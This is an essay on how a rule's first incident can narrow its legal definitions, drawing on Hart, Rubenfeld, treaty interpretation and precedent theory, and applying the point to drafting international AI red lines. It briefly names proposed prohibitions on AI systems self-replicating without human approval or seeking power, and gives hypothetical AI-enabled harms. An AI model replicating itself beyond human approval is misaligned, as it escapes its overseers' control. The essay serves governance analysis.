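# How a First Incident Can Narrow a Legal Definition, and What This Means for AI Red Lines

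## What does it mean for a first incident to narrow a legal term?

Minamata disease is poisoning by methylmercury in fish and shellfish, and it came to light in 1956 around Minamata Bay in Japan. *Survey of the Extent of the Persisting Effects of Methylmercury Pollution* explains that Japan's 1977 criteria for recognising a victim require disturbed sensation in all four limbs and at least one graver sign, such as loss of coordination. Surveys after a second outbreak in 1965 found people with disturbed sensation but no graver sign, according to *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea*, and the criteria exclude them.

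People often write laws and treaties in response to a particular event. A rule's *founding incident* is the event that prompted it, or that people chiefly had in mind when they wrote or first applied it. This incident usually supplies the first *paradigm case*, an example that everyone agrees a legal term covers and that lawyers compare doubtful cases with. An *incidental feature* is a fact about the founding incident that does not matter to why people condemned the conduct. *Paradigm-case narrowing* means treating features of the paradigm case as requirements of the term when the rule's purpose does not need them. The phrase is a label used here for convenience, not an established legal term.

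In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how quickly he moved, or that he put the hat under the seat. He can do this with common sense and some knowledge of what adults care about. People who inherit a rule made after a disaster must likewise work out which details of the disaster matter to the rule, but they can rely less on common sense.

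The problem now bears on artificial intelligence (AI), where many people want governments to agree on *red lines*. A red line is an agreed prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that the parties regard as unacceptable in all circumstances. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article by civil society authors on the OECD's AI site, refers to "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". The idea draws heavily on arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the claim that some risks require prohibition rather than careful management. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

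The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes using evidence from incident monitoring to identify, refine and enforce red lines. That is sensible, but it also means that the first serious AI incidents may become the examples on which the red lines are modeled. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer argues that a concrete case makes for worse law whenever it does not represent the range of events the rule will cover.

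### Floor and ceiling

A legal term narrows when people shift from treating its paradigm case as a *floor*, meaning the term must cover at least that case, to treating it as a *ceiling*, meaning the term covers only cases like it. The two readings give the same answers as long as new cases resemble the paradigm. They give different answers when a new case falls within the rule's purpose but lacks some feature of the paradigm.

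Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gives the best-known account of how settled examples relate to doubtful ones. His example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that general words need "a core of settled meaning" for people to communicate, and that "a penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds this core. A case in the penumbra shares some features with the standard instance but lacks others or has new ones. Logic cannot settle such a case, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding it.

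On Hart's account, the core is only the minimum that a rule covers. An aeroplane is unlike a car, which puts it in the penumbra, where it is still open whether the rule applies. Concluding that an aeroplane is not a vehicle just because it is unlike a car skips the decision that Hart thought unavoidable.

Hart came closer to describing the mistake itself in the 1961 chapter. One way to hide the need for a decision, Hart wrote, is to freeze a rule's meaning by picking out certain features of the plain case and insisting that they are "both necessary and sufficient". If the features are sufficient, the rule covers anything that has them, however foolish the result, and the park-keeper must turn away a child in an electric toy car. Treating them as necessary lets anything without them escape the rule, however much harm it does. Hart objected to the first effect, that freezing forces us to include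 cases we would wish to exclude. Paradigm-case narrowing is the second, since it excludes cases we would wish to include. Hart is therefore good authority for how the narrowing happens, but not for any claim that law commonly errs on the narrow side.

Hart also accepted that a rule's wording properly sets some necessary conditions. A brass band may ruin the peace of the park, but a rule against vehicles doesn't cover it because a band is not a vehicle. So a limit on what a term covers doesn't by itself show that the first incident narrowed the term. That depends on whether the limit comes from the word's meaning or only from the example.

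The American constitutional scholar Jed Rubenfeld built a theory on the floor reading. In *On Fidelity in Constitutional Law*, Rubenfeld (1997) imagined an Alabama statute of 1999 that bars black people from the legal profession, from juries and from owning property. A court that upheld it would have misread the Fourteenth Amendment, the guarantee of "equal protection of the laws" adopted after the Civil War, because the people who fought for the guarantee meant it to forbid disabilities of that kind. Rubenfeld calls these core prohibitions "ineradicable". On his theory, judges must find a principle that accounts for them and apply it to every other case, whatever the framers expected. He treats what the framers meant to permit as "of no consequence", so a ban on sex discrimination can follow from the ban on race discrimination even if every framer intended to permit sex discrimination.

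Rubenfeld's 2005 book named these two sorts of expectation, as *Grand Visions in an Age of Conflict* (Powell 2006) explains. An *Application Understanding* is a specific belief, held when a provision was new, that the provision prohibits a certain thing. A *No-Application Understanding* is a belief that it does not prohibit a certain thing. Americans originally understood the Free Speech Clause to prohibit censorship and prosecutions for seditious libel (criticism of the government, treated as a crime), and did not think it applied to prosecutions for blasphemy. The Supreme Court still follows the first understanding and abandoned the second long ago. If even an actual belief that a right does not cover something does not bind later judges, the fact that nobody thought of a case should bind them even less, and that is the usual situation when a rule follows an incident.

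Powell, a constitutional lawyer with no stake in the theory, thought it accurately described what courts do, and found that the Court had seldom if ever rejected a paradigm case. Rubenfeld admitted two possible exceptions: a 1934 decision on the clause that protects contracts, and presidents' use of military force without a declaration of war. In *Reply to Commentators*, Rubenfeld (2006) repeated that if the 1934 decision really does abandon a paradigm case, it "is wrong and should be overturned". Courts therefore seem to have been fairly consistent in treating paradigm cases as the minimum a term covers. Those cases don't settle how much more the term should cover because, as Rubenfeld concedes, more than one principle will fit them, and judges will differ over which to adopt.

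Akhil Amar, another constitutional scholar, accepts the floor but thinks that some founding exclusions bind too. *A Dialogue* (Amar and Rubenfeld, 2006) uses voting as the test case. The Fourteenth Amendment's backers repeatedly insisted in public that it covered civil rights and not political rights such as the vote. Amar believes the amendment would have failed without those assurances. He also finds the distinction in the text's language of citizenship and its "privileges" and "immunities", and asks what the Fifteenth Amendment, on race and voting, was for if the Fourteenth already protected the vote. Rubenfeld asks in return how a law that denies people the vote because they were born black could fail to brand them as inferior. The two agree on racial segregation. Some of the amendment's supporters expected it to leave segregation alone, but they didn't write that into the text, so neither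 scholar thinks a judge must honour the expectation. They dispute the force of an exclusion that people argued for openly and put into words, and neither defends a limit that went unnoticed when it was introduced.

The floor reading may not carry over to other kinds of rule. Rubenfeld defends it as part of a theory of how a people governs itself over time, by writing down commitments and living up to them, and a treaty between states or a criminal statute is not obviously a commitment of that sort. The reading also reverses when a provision grants power instead of limiting it. According to a footnote in the 1997 article, what the founders meant such a provision to authorise is fixed, and what they meant it to prohibit does not matter. A red line is a prohibition, so this reversal does not affect it. But a red line may well threaten companies and individuals with penalties, whereas a constitutional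 right restrains the state, and courts have a respectable argument for applying the ceiling reading to penal rules.

The U.S. Supreme Court made the fair-warning argument in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). The case concerned a stolen aeroplane and a federal statute that made it a crime to take a stolen vehicle across state lines. The statute's definition included "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Court agreed that "vehicle" could refer to a conveyance on land, water or air, but held that in everyday speech the word calls up the picture of a thing moving on land. It declined to extend the statute to aircraft "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies". It reasoned that people are entitled to fair warning, in language they will understand, of what the law will do to them if they cross a line.

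### Text, interpretation and threshold

A rule can be narrowed in three places, and each needs a different fix. Suppose a man drives a delivery van around the lawns of a town park one Sunday with the radio blaring. The town council then bans vehicles from the park and says the ban is meant to protect peace and quiet.

The narrowing may be in the *text*. If the council bans only "delivery vans", no honest reading of the rule will keep out a quad bike. The council would have to amend the rule to do that.

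The narrowing may come in later *interpretation*. Here the council wrote "vehicle", which is broad enough to cover a quad bike, but the magistrate compares the quad bike with the van, observes that it has no cargo space, and acquits the rider. The text has not changed, so a later magistrate could take the other view without the council amending it, though each acquittal makes that a little harder.

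The narrowing may also lie in a *threshold*, the amount of harm a rule requires before it applies. Suppose the council bans any vehicle louder than a certain number of decibels and sets the limit just below the noise of the van. Everyone agrees that scooters are vehicles, but forty of them, each under the limit, can spoil the whole afternoon without breaking the rule. This kind of narrowing is the hardest to spot because a number looks neutral, even when it was chosen to fit the van. To fix it, the council would have to lower the limit or measure the scooters' combined noise.

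A rule can be narrowed in both its wording and its application. The Minamata criteria explicitly require the more serious sign, and according to the *Survey*, actual judgments are even stricter.

### Four questions

Calling a definition too narrow means little without a baseline to compare it with. The baseline could be the dictionary meaning, the drafters' private intentions, or the critic's own idea of a good rule. The most useful baseline is the rule's stated purpose, because anyone can look it up and it does not depend on the critic's preferences.

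Lon Fuller's answer to Hart supports the choice. In Schauer's retelling (*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, 2008), Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller denied that anyone could know whether the rule excluded it without first asking what the rule was for. Fuller's example uses purpose to let something out of a rule, but the same reasoning can bring something in. Schauer also distinguishes the purpose that a reasonable person would see a law as serving from the state of mind of its drafters. A rule is therefore not confined to vans just because its drafters could think only of the van.

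With that baseline, four questions separate narrowing from other reasons why a rule might miss a case:

1. Was there an identifiable founding incident, real or imagined?
2. Does the limiting feature come from that incident?
3. Would the rule's stated purpose cover cases that lack the feature?
4. Is there no independent reason for the feature?

A case is a clear instance only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The first question allows imagined incidents because lawmakers often work from a scenario, as they would in drafting a red line against AI help with biological weapons. The second question excludes coincidence, since a feature may match the incident perfectly but come from an older statute that the drafters copied. Drafting records are the best evidence of where a feature came from.

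The third question does not always have a clear answer. Hart argued that lawmakers are limited by a "relative indeterminacy of aim" as well as by ignorance of the future. Until somebody thinks of the electric toy car, the council has not decided whether a little peace should give way to the children's pleasure, so rereading the words "peace and quiet" will not settle the matter. A purpose can also be stated broadly or narrowly, and a critic who wants a wide rule will be tempted to state it broadly. If the stated purpose gives no clear answer, the right conclusion is that the case is open, not that the definition is too narrow.

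*McBoyle* illustrates the fourth question. The Court's picture of a thing moving on land looks very much like a paradigm case used to limit a term, and the Court was willing to suppose that a similar policy might apply to aircraft. But fair warning is a reason for the limit that does not depend on which vehicles thieves stole first. That reason may seem weak on the facts, since a thief hardly needs warning that stealing an aeroplane is wrong, but it still makes the decision at best a doubtful instance of narrowing.

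AI red lines also have a reason to be narrow that is independent of any first incident, since somebody must be able to test for a breach. The OECD.AI article describes drawing one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that is definitely not, then shrinking the grey area between them through analysis and case studies. It suggests that a line against "autonomous self-replication", meaning an AI system that copies or improves itself without human approval, would be easier to define than one against "power-seeking", because self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. A drafter could therefore include a feature in a red line because it is testable, not because the first incident had it. But the features easiest to test for may well be those of an incident that investigators have already examined in detail, so the fourth question should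 include whether another equally testable feature would have served the purpose while excluding less.

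## How do the facts of one incident become conditions of a rule?

Several accepted methods of legal interpretation require lawyers to consider the event that prompted a rule, and with each method they can turn a fact about that event into a requirement. Under other methods, lawyers ignore the event but resolve doubts in favour of the narrower reading. Some of these methods can widen a rule as easily as narrow it, so it helps to identify the step at which the narrowing happens.

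### Describing the mischief

The *mischief rule* is one of the oldest methods of interpreting statutes in English law. In *Heydon's Case* (1584), a dispute over land, the judges held that anyone interpreting a statute should ask what the common law was before the statute, what "mischief and defect" the common law failed to provide for, what remedy Parliament chose, and what the true reason for the remedy was. Judges must then read the statute so as to "suppress the mischief, and advance the remedy".

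The founding incident matters when a magistrate asks what mischief the rule was meant to address, because people usually learn of a mischief from an event. In the town council example, the mischief might be that a man drove a delivery van round the lawns, that people drive motor vehicles in the park, or that people spoil its peace and quiet. All three descriptions fit what happened that Sunday. A magistrate will acquit the quad-bike rider if they define the mischief as driving a delivery van, but not if they define it as spoiling the peace and quiet.

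Judges have the same difficulty when they work out what an earlier judgment decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, although it had no contract with that person. A later judge could describe the harmful item as a drink, something people consume, a product people use, or anything that can injure people if its maker is careless. The court's reasoning as a whole usually supports one description over the others, but sometimes leaves the choice unclear.

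Under the mischief rule, interpreters also choose which description of the incident to use by asking the true reason for the remedy. An interpreter who skips this question is left with whatever description comes to mind first. The judges in *Heydon's Case* asked it, and held that copyhold, a humble kind of tenure under the lord of a manor, was an "estate for life" within the statute. They also told judges to suppress "subtle inventions and evasions" that would keep the mischief going, and they meant all this to apply to penal statutes as well. The mischief rule is therefore good authority for a broad reading, and it narrows a rule only when somebody describes the mischief too specifically.

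Under the maxim *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", lawyers read general words that follow a list as covering only the class to which the listed items belong. Suppose the council responds to the van incident by banning "delivery vans, lorries and other vehicles". A magistrate could decide that the common class is goods vehicles and allow the quad bike. But vans and lorries are also motor vehicles, and the maxim provides no way to choose between the two classes. When the listed items all come from one incident, the class is likely to resemble that incident. In *McBoyle*, the statute listed automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons and motorcycles before "any other self-propelled vehicle". All the listed vehicles run on land, which made it easier for the Court to exclude aeroplanes.

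### Reading a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires interpreters to start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 then allows them to consult the preparatory work, meaning drafts and negotiating records, and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. They may use this material to confirm a meaning they have already reached, but they may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves them with something ambiguous, obscure, or manifestly absurd or unreasonable. The founding incident is one of those circumstances and is often discussed at length in the records, so formally interpreters consider it only after applying Article 31, as supplementary material.

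Practice is looser. Thirlway (2013), in *The Law and Procedure of the International Court of Justice*, finds that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, mostly consults drafting records to confirm a reading. The lawyer Shabtai Rosenne had already objected to this description while the Vienna Convention was still in draft. He said the parties had always put the records fully before the judges, so the idea that judges used them only for confirmation was "coming close to a legal fiction". If Rosenne was right, judges will often have read about the disaster before they decide what the words mean.

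Interpreters can read about a disaster in a treaty's drafting records without having to limit the treaty to it. Thirlway insists that interpreters consult these records to learn what the terms mean, and that why the drafters used those terms is "a different question, and not necessarily a relevant one". An incident mostly explains why a treaty exists, so on this view most of what the records contain about it should not limit the treaty.

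In the *LaGrand* case, the ICJ separated the drafters' reasons for choosing a word from the word's meaning. The Court's Statute empowers it to "indicate" provisional measures, which are interim steps to protect the parties' rights. The drafters of the original text preferred "indicate" to "order" because the Court had no means of enforcing its decisions. The ICJ held that the measures bind states anyway, because a measure can be binding even if the Court cannot enforce it. Thirlway thinks this went too far, because the drafters had considered and rejected a word for binding measures, and a court should not correct their mistake by reading that word back in. Likewise, drafters of a red line limit the rule if they write "physical damage" because the last incident involved some, even if that is a poor reason, but not if they write "damage" while picturing physical damage.

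The ICJ has also refused to read an unwritten limit into a general word. In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case, Canada had limited the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about "vessels fishing" in a certain area of sea. Spain argued that the reservation applied only to stateless vessels, and so not to a Spanish one. The Court answered that Canada could easily have qualified the word "vessels" if it had meant that. The same reasoning would apply equally well to a prohibition.

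The argument from missing words can also narrow a rule, because an opponent can reply that the drafters could easily have mentioned the new case and didn't. Thirlway notes that the argument depends on an assumption, seldom stated, that one would have expected to find the missing words. In a case about Nauru's mined-out phosphate lands, the ICJ held that an agreement that didn't mention the island's claim to have the land restored had not waived that claim. Judge Oda thought the Nauruans had to reserve the claim expressly at such a critical moment or lose it. The judges disagreed about what a careful drafter would have written. Nobody expects a drafter to mention a kind of harm that no one has yet imagined, so silence about it is weak evidence either way.

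A text's purpose does not always extend it to a case its drafters did not foresee. Guinea-Bissau and Senegal asked an arbitral tribunal whether a 1960 agreement on their maritime boundary was binding and, "in the event of a negative answer", to draw the boundary itself. The tribunal answered that the agreement was binding but settled only part of the boundary, and it declined to draw the rest. Guinea-Bissau objected that the whole purpose of the arbitration had been to get a complete boundary. The ICJ accepted that both states wanted one. But each had expected to get it through a different answer, and they had not agreed on what the tribunal should do if the answer was partly yes, so the Court kept to the words of their agreement, which did not cover that case.

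The purpose may also be narrow. The ICJ read a 1955 treaty between France and Libya as meant to settle all their frontier questions. It read an 1891 convention on Borneo as meant only to fix the frontier in the area the convention covered, so the convention did not decide who owned two islands further out to sea. Thirlway observes that interpreters normally find a treaty's purpose by reading its text. If that text is full of details from one incident, they may conclude that the purpose was only to deal with incidents like it. A preamble that states the purpose in general terms therefore helps prevent a narrow reading. The ordinary meaning of a term is in principle its meaning when the states concluded the treaty, although they may have intended that meaning to change over time.

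### Doubt and silence

Criminal law also favours narrow readings. Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. If the definition is ambiguous, they must favour the person under investigation or on trial. Once a founding incident has made a narrow reading plausible, the definition is arguably ambiguous, and the accused then gets the benefit of that reading. The article does not determine which facts of the incident narrow the definition in the first place. The fair-warning argument in *McBoyle* is a good reason for such a rule where a person may go to prison. It is a much weaker reason when the question is whether a state has broken a commitment, which Article 22(2) does not govern.

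States also benefit from a presumption, which lawyers call the *Lotus presumption* and usually put as the principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. It comes from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. The Court disagreed, holding that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

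The *Lotus* presumption makes any earlier narrowing more serious. If a red line covers only AI attacks that cause physical damage, a state can argue that it is free to mount all others, at least where no other rule forbids them. In 2010 Judge Bruno Simma of the ICJ criticized the presumption as part of "an old, tired view of international law". In its 2009 judgment on navigation rights along the San Juan River, the ICJ agreed that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but denied that treaty provisions setting such limits must therefore be read narrowly from the outset. On that approach, the presumption applies where a treaty is silent, but doesn't help decide how much its words cover.

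### Adding a condition to an earlier decision

Once someone has applied a rule to the founding incident, people can argue about that decision as well as the rule's text. *Distinguishing* means declining to follow an earlier decision because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongfully gives away trust property. A court rules that a recipient who did not pay must return the property. In a later case, the recipient also did not pay but has since relied on the gift, for example by using the property as security for a loan. The later court may rule that a recipient in that position can keep it.

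The legal philosopher Joseph Raz saw this as a limited power to change the rule. The later court must keep every condition in the original ruling, and the new ruling must still support the result of the first case. Both requirements are met here because the first recipient had not relied on the gift. A court can therefore add a condition only if the first case satisfied it, though the condition can be that something did *not* happen. If a state was behind the first incident, a later decision-maker can add "and a state was responsible" but not "and a private company was responsible".

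Grant Lamond, in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), denies that precedents lay down rules. On Lamond's account, the first court weighs the reasons in the case before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. They may distinguish it only if the difference between the cases provides a stronger reason against the earlier outcome than any present in the first case. A court could not distinguish two cases just because one trust concerned land and the other shares, unless that difference affected who should bear the loss. McBride argues in *No Reasons* (2018) that the core of Lamond's account gives the same results as Raz's. If so, Lamond's test may exclude fewer incidental features than it appears to.

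The philosopher John Horty formalised Lamond's idea as the *reason model*. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, explains the model using example cases about passengers who want to take animals on a plane. A case consists of the facts that favour each side, the reason the court gave, and the outcome. In the first case, a passenger has a pet crocodile. It is restrained by a cage or leash, which favours the passenger, but it poses a safety risk, which favours the airline. The court rules for the airline because of the risk. In doing so, it ranks the risk above the restraint, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

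The next passenger's dog is also on a leash and also a risk, but it is an assistance animal. That fact is new, so the court is free to find for the passenger because of it, and the decision ranks assistance above risk. A third passenger then brings an assistance dog that is not on a leash. On the reason model this passenger must win, because the only fact in the airline's favor is the risk, which the previous decision ranked below assistance.

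A court that dislikes this result can avoid it by what Mullins calls *restrictive reinterpretation*. It can reread the second case to say that the passenger won because the dog was an assistance animal *and* was on a leash. The earlier court never gave the leash as a reason, but the leash was among the facts, so the passenger still wins under the new reading. Mullins's model lets the court add any fact that was present and favoured the winner, but no others.

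Paradigm-case narrowing is the same move. An adviser who wants to exclude a new AI harm points to something the founding incident had and the new one lacks, and treats it as part of why everyone condemned the incident. The adviser may call this ordinary distinguishing and present the missing feature as a new fact in favour of the accused. An example from Mullins shows when this works and when it doesn't. The lack of a leash is a reason to side with the airline. In a dispute over stolen trade secrets, a bribe to the owner's employee counts against the defendant, but the lack of a bribe favours neither side. A feature is incidental when its absence, like that of the bribe, favours neither side. For example, if a victim has lost everything, it is no defence that the attacker did it in several steps.

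Horty regards this rereading as overruling the earlier case by implication. Lamond counts it as a common form of distinguishing, and Mullins calls it "constrained overruling" because the facts and outcome of the earlier case survive. Ordinary distinguishing adds to what the cases have settled, as in the assistance dog example, while restrictive reinterpretation only subtracts from it. Mullins would therefore limit restrictive reinterpretation to courts that can also overrule. Restrictive reinterpretation is not always bad. The House of Lords used it to weaken an English doctrine that stopped workers from holding their employer liable for injuries caused by fellow employees, confining the old cases to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

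### Sixteen rules from one incident

A single incident can fit many different rules. Suppose a state uses an AI system to wreck power stations in a neighbouring country in a single night. Governments then ban the use of AI to cause serious harm to the public, and everyone agrees that the ban covers the attack. The attack has four features that may be incidental: physical damage, a state actor, a single event and a cross-border effect. A rule can either require each feature or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules, from the widest, which requires none of the features, to the narrowest, which requires all four. Because the attack had all four, all 16 rules cover it, and agreement about the attack gives no reason to choose one rule over another.

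Now suppose a company's AI system drains the savings of people in several countries over two years. This incident has a cross-border effect but lacks the other three features. Only two of the sixteen rules cover it: the one that requires no incidental feature and the one that requires a cross-border effect. If the body in charge of the ban holds that the ban applies, its decision eliminates the other fourteen. A further ruling on a similar loss within one country would decide between the remaining two.

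A ruling that the ban does *not* apply is much less informative when several features are missing, because it leaves open which of them mattered:

| Features the second incident lacks | Rules left if the ban covers it | Rules left if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 8 |
| Two | 4 | 12 |
| Three | 2 | 14 |
| Four | 1 | 15 |

The variety of later incidents matters more than their number. Ten more attacks on power stations in neighbouring countries, all just like the first, would be consistent with all sixteen rules. But two incidents can rule out all but the widest rule if one involves neither physical damage nor a state actor, and the other is not a single event and has no cross-border effect. The covered cases then have no incidental feature in common.

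The arithmetic assumes that one rule must account for every case. A determined lawyer can reject that assumption and confine each case to its own facts. Mullins describes how this would work with the animals. Suppose a fourth passenger had bought a ticket for an animal and won because it was an assistance animal. A later court could reread an earlier case as depending on the leash and this one as depending on the ticket, then find against a passenger whose assistance dog had neither. If courts may do this without limit, their reasons no longer constrain anyone, and each case binds only where a new one is at least as strong on its facts. In the AI example, the lawyer would say that the ban covers harms like the first, second or third incident. A new harm that lacks all four features would then fall outside the ban, even though the earlier cases have no single feature in common.

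Mullins suggests that a court that rereads one case should have to reread related cases in the same way. The lawyer's move would then fail, because the leash was not a fact of the ticket case. As more courts apply the same reason in different circumstances, fewer rereadings are possible. But Mullins is inclined to see this as a requirement of coherence, so a court that ignored it would look "opportunistic or unprincipled" but would not break any rule of precedent. How well a second incident protects a red line therefore depends partly on how much the people applying the red line mind looking unprincipled.

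### Where precedent does not bind

One objection to applying this to a treaty is that Raz, Lamond and Horty were writing about the common law, and international courts don't have its doctrine of binding precedent. Under Article 59 of the ICJ's Statute, a decision of the Court binds only the parties, and only in that particular case. Many disputes about a red line would also never reach a court.

International lawyers still reason from earlier cases. The ICJ does so openly. Thirlway reports that when Iran relied on a treaty of friendship with the United States, the Court invoked its own finding on a similar treaty between the United States and Nicaragua. A foreign ministry's legal adviser asked whether an incident crosses a red line will likewise start with incidents that other governments have already condemned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many kinds of institutions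 treat their past decisions as a constraint, and cite them as analogies even when the new question is different. Lawyers in France regularly cite earlier cases to judges, even though French judgments do not mention them.

Article 59 changes the argument but offers little reassurance, because no adviser has to accept a restriction, or a widening, just because an earlier tribunal adopted it. In the sixteen-rules example, the case of the drained savings eliminated fourteen rules because everyone treated the ruling as settled. A government that preferred one of the fourteen could say that the ruling bound only the parties, and go back to the founding incident, which is the one case nobody disputes. An argument by analogy should rest on the reason for the earlier decision, and incidental features would then not matter. But without a court to hold them to that, advisers can as easily argue from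 how much the two incidents look alike.

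## Do people take the vivid case for the typical one?

An adviser who bases an argument on how similar two incidents look may simply be serving a client. But people can also honestly believe that the incident they know best shows what the rest will be like. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s, and legal scholars have used their findings to explain why a single case can lead to bad law. The findings explain well why rule-makers misjudge future cases. They don't explain as well why the resulting rule would be too narrow, since the same error can also make it too broad.

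### Judging the field from one case

Anyone who makes a rule has to estimate what sort of cases it will govern. Schauer argues that judges do this badly because one case is right in front of them, and relies on three findings about human judgment. *Availability* is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. After a recent hurricane, for instance, people expect more hurricanes over the next ten years. *Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first value we see and adjust too little. *Issue framing* occurs when emphasis on some considerations leads people to base their opinions on those and neglect others. A judge imagining future cases will therefore think mostly of ones that share the striking features of the present case.

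Judges also have to decide the case, which narrows their attention further. Schauer compares them to pilots who fail to see another aeroplane because they are concentrating on the controls. He argues that judges can give a real case too much weight even though it gives them useful information, because people in the psychologists' experiments did the same with informative examples. A neighbour's trouble with a Volvo, for example, is some evidence about Volvos, but less than most people think.

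*Kumho Tire* (1999) shows how this could happen in court. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what expert testimony federal courts should admit. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on its design and manufacture, although its owner had driven it until it was bald and had it badly repaired several times. Schauer thinks the Court wrote a rule aimed at bogus experts without knowing how many future experts would be bogus. He accepts that his examples may be unrepresentative, and offers them to show that the distortion can happen, not how often it does.

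Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, extend the argument to laws that follow notorious events. The Brady Law, a U.S. gun-control statute, is named after President Reagan's press secretary, who was permanently injured by a bullet meant for the president. Most gun control is aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence, so the shooting was an odd model for it. Schauer and Zeckhauser allow that a famous case is sometimes typical, and they doubt that a legislature would ever respond to one with a law that failed to deal with it. Similar political pressure would almost certainly make a red line written after an AI disaster cover that disaster, but would do nothing to extend it further.

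Schauer and Zeckhauser mostly worry about rules that reach too far. They compare a case to an object that casts a shadow, and say a policy should apply only to situations inside the shadow. A famous case seems to cast a bigger shadow than it does, so people also apply the policy in the half-lit area around it. Schauer and Zeckhauser call this the "penumbra problem", which has little to do with Hart's penumbra of doubtful cases.

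Their main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders whose errors were mostly trivial. A jury awarded him $500,000, although only about 394 copies of the edition circulated in the state, according to the Supreme Court's opinion. The Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for any public official to win a libel case. The rule also governs more ordinary disputes, such as one over a newspaper's claim that a local official misused public money. The Court may have chosen a good rule, but it based the rule on an unusual case and applied it to ordinary ones, which is the opposite of narrowing.

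The same misjudgment can make a rule too narrow. Suppose that 10 of the next 100 serious AI harms will be sudden and 90 gradual. Because the first one was sudden, the drafters guess that 90 will be. If they add the word "sudden" to the definition, they will expect to miss 10 harms but will actually miss 90. Drafters who expect to miss so few harms have no strong reason to leave the condition out. The rule will be too broad if they use general words and a remedy designed for the vivid case, and too narrow if they turn that case's features into conditions. Schauer is good authority that people make this misjudgment, but not that it usually narrows rules.

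### Courts, legislatures and second chances

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts Schauer's main point but thinks traditional common-law habits partly correct the bias. Judges who search old decisions for a rule or an analogy come across other sets of facts. If the present case tempts them to change a sound rule, they will normally find at least one earlier case in which the rule worked well. The search helps even if they follow none of the cases. Sherwin has no data on how much it helps, and concedes that reasoning by analogy may make the bias worse by keeping the court's inquiry narrow.

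This remedy needs earlier cases, and after a founding incident there may be hardly any. Drafters could look at neighbouring fields or near misses, but they don't have to. Sherwin also points out that anchoring mainly affects numerical estimates. It is therefore more likely to distort a threshold than a definition. If the first AI disaster kills 200 people, a negotiator who proposes a threshold of 100 deaths may think it generous.

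Even a large stock of past cases may settle few new ones. In a simulation, Schauer and Zeckhauser treated a new case as settled only if it was at least as bad in every respect as one the defendant had lost, or no worse in any respect than one the defendant had won. With 100 past cases that differ in one respect, fewer than 2% of new cases remain open. The share rises to more than 20% with two respects, almost half with three, and nearly all with ten. Real incidents differ in dozens of ways, so reading old cases can broaden a judge's view even when they don't settle the new one.

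Mistakes can also last because nobody challenges them. Schauer observes that people seldom litigate when an earlier ruling has made the answer clear, even if the ruling was wrong. This is a particular problem when a definition is too narrow, because if everyone believes that a red line covers only sudden harm, lawyers will tell victims of gradual harm not to bring claims, and no tribunal will be able to reconsider the definition. Schauer advises courts to decide the first case on narrow grounds and wait for more cases before making a general rule. That fits the floor reading, because a court can hold that a ban covers the first incident without deciding what else it covers. But Schauer warns that anchoring and framing may lead judges to interpret later cases in light of the first.

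Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* compares courts with legislatures and finds neither generally superior. Courts see individuals, and irrelevant details about individuals affect people's judgment. In one experiment he cites, people read about a pilot who survived a crash and then died on the walk to safety. They would award more compensation if the pilot had walked ninety-nine miles rather than one. Rachlinski presumes that no legislature would adopt a rule that based compensation on the distance walked.

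Another of his examples shows how sympathy can affect a legal category. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide a libel claim about a message on an internet bulletin board. Part of the question was whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper, which would give the defendant more protection. Some participants read good things about the defendant's character and others read bad things. This changed their views on both who should win and whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. If officials behave the same way, their opinion of the company or state behind a new AI incident could affect whether they think the incident resembles the first one.

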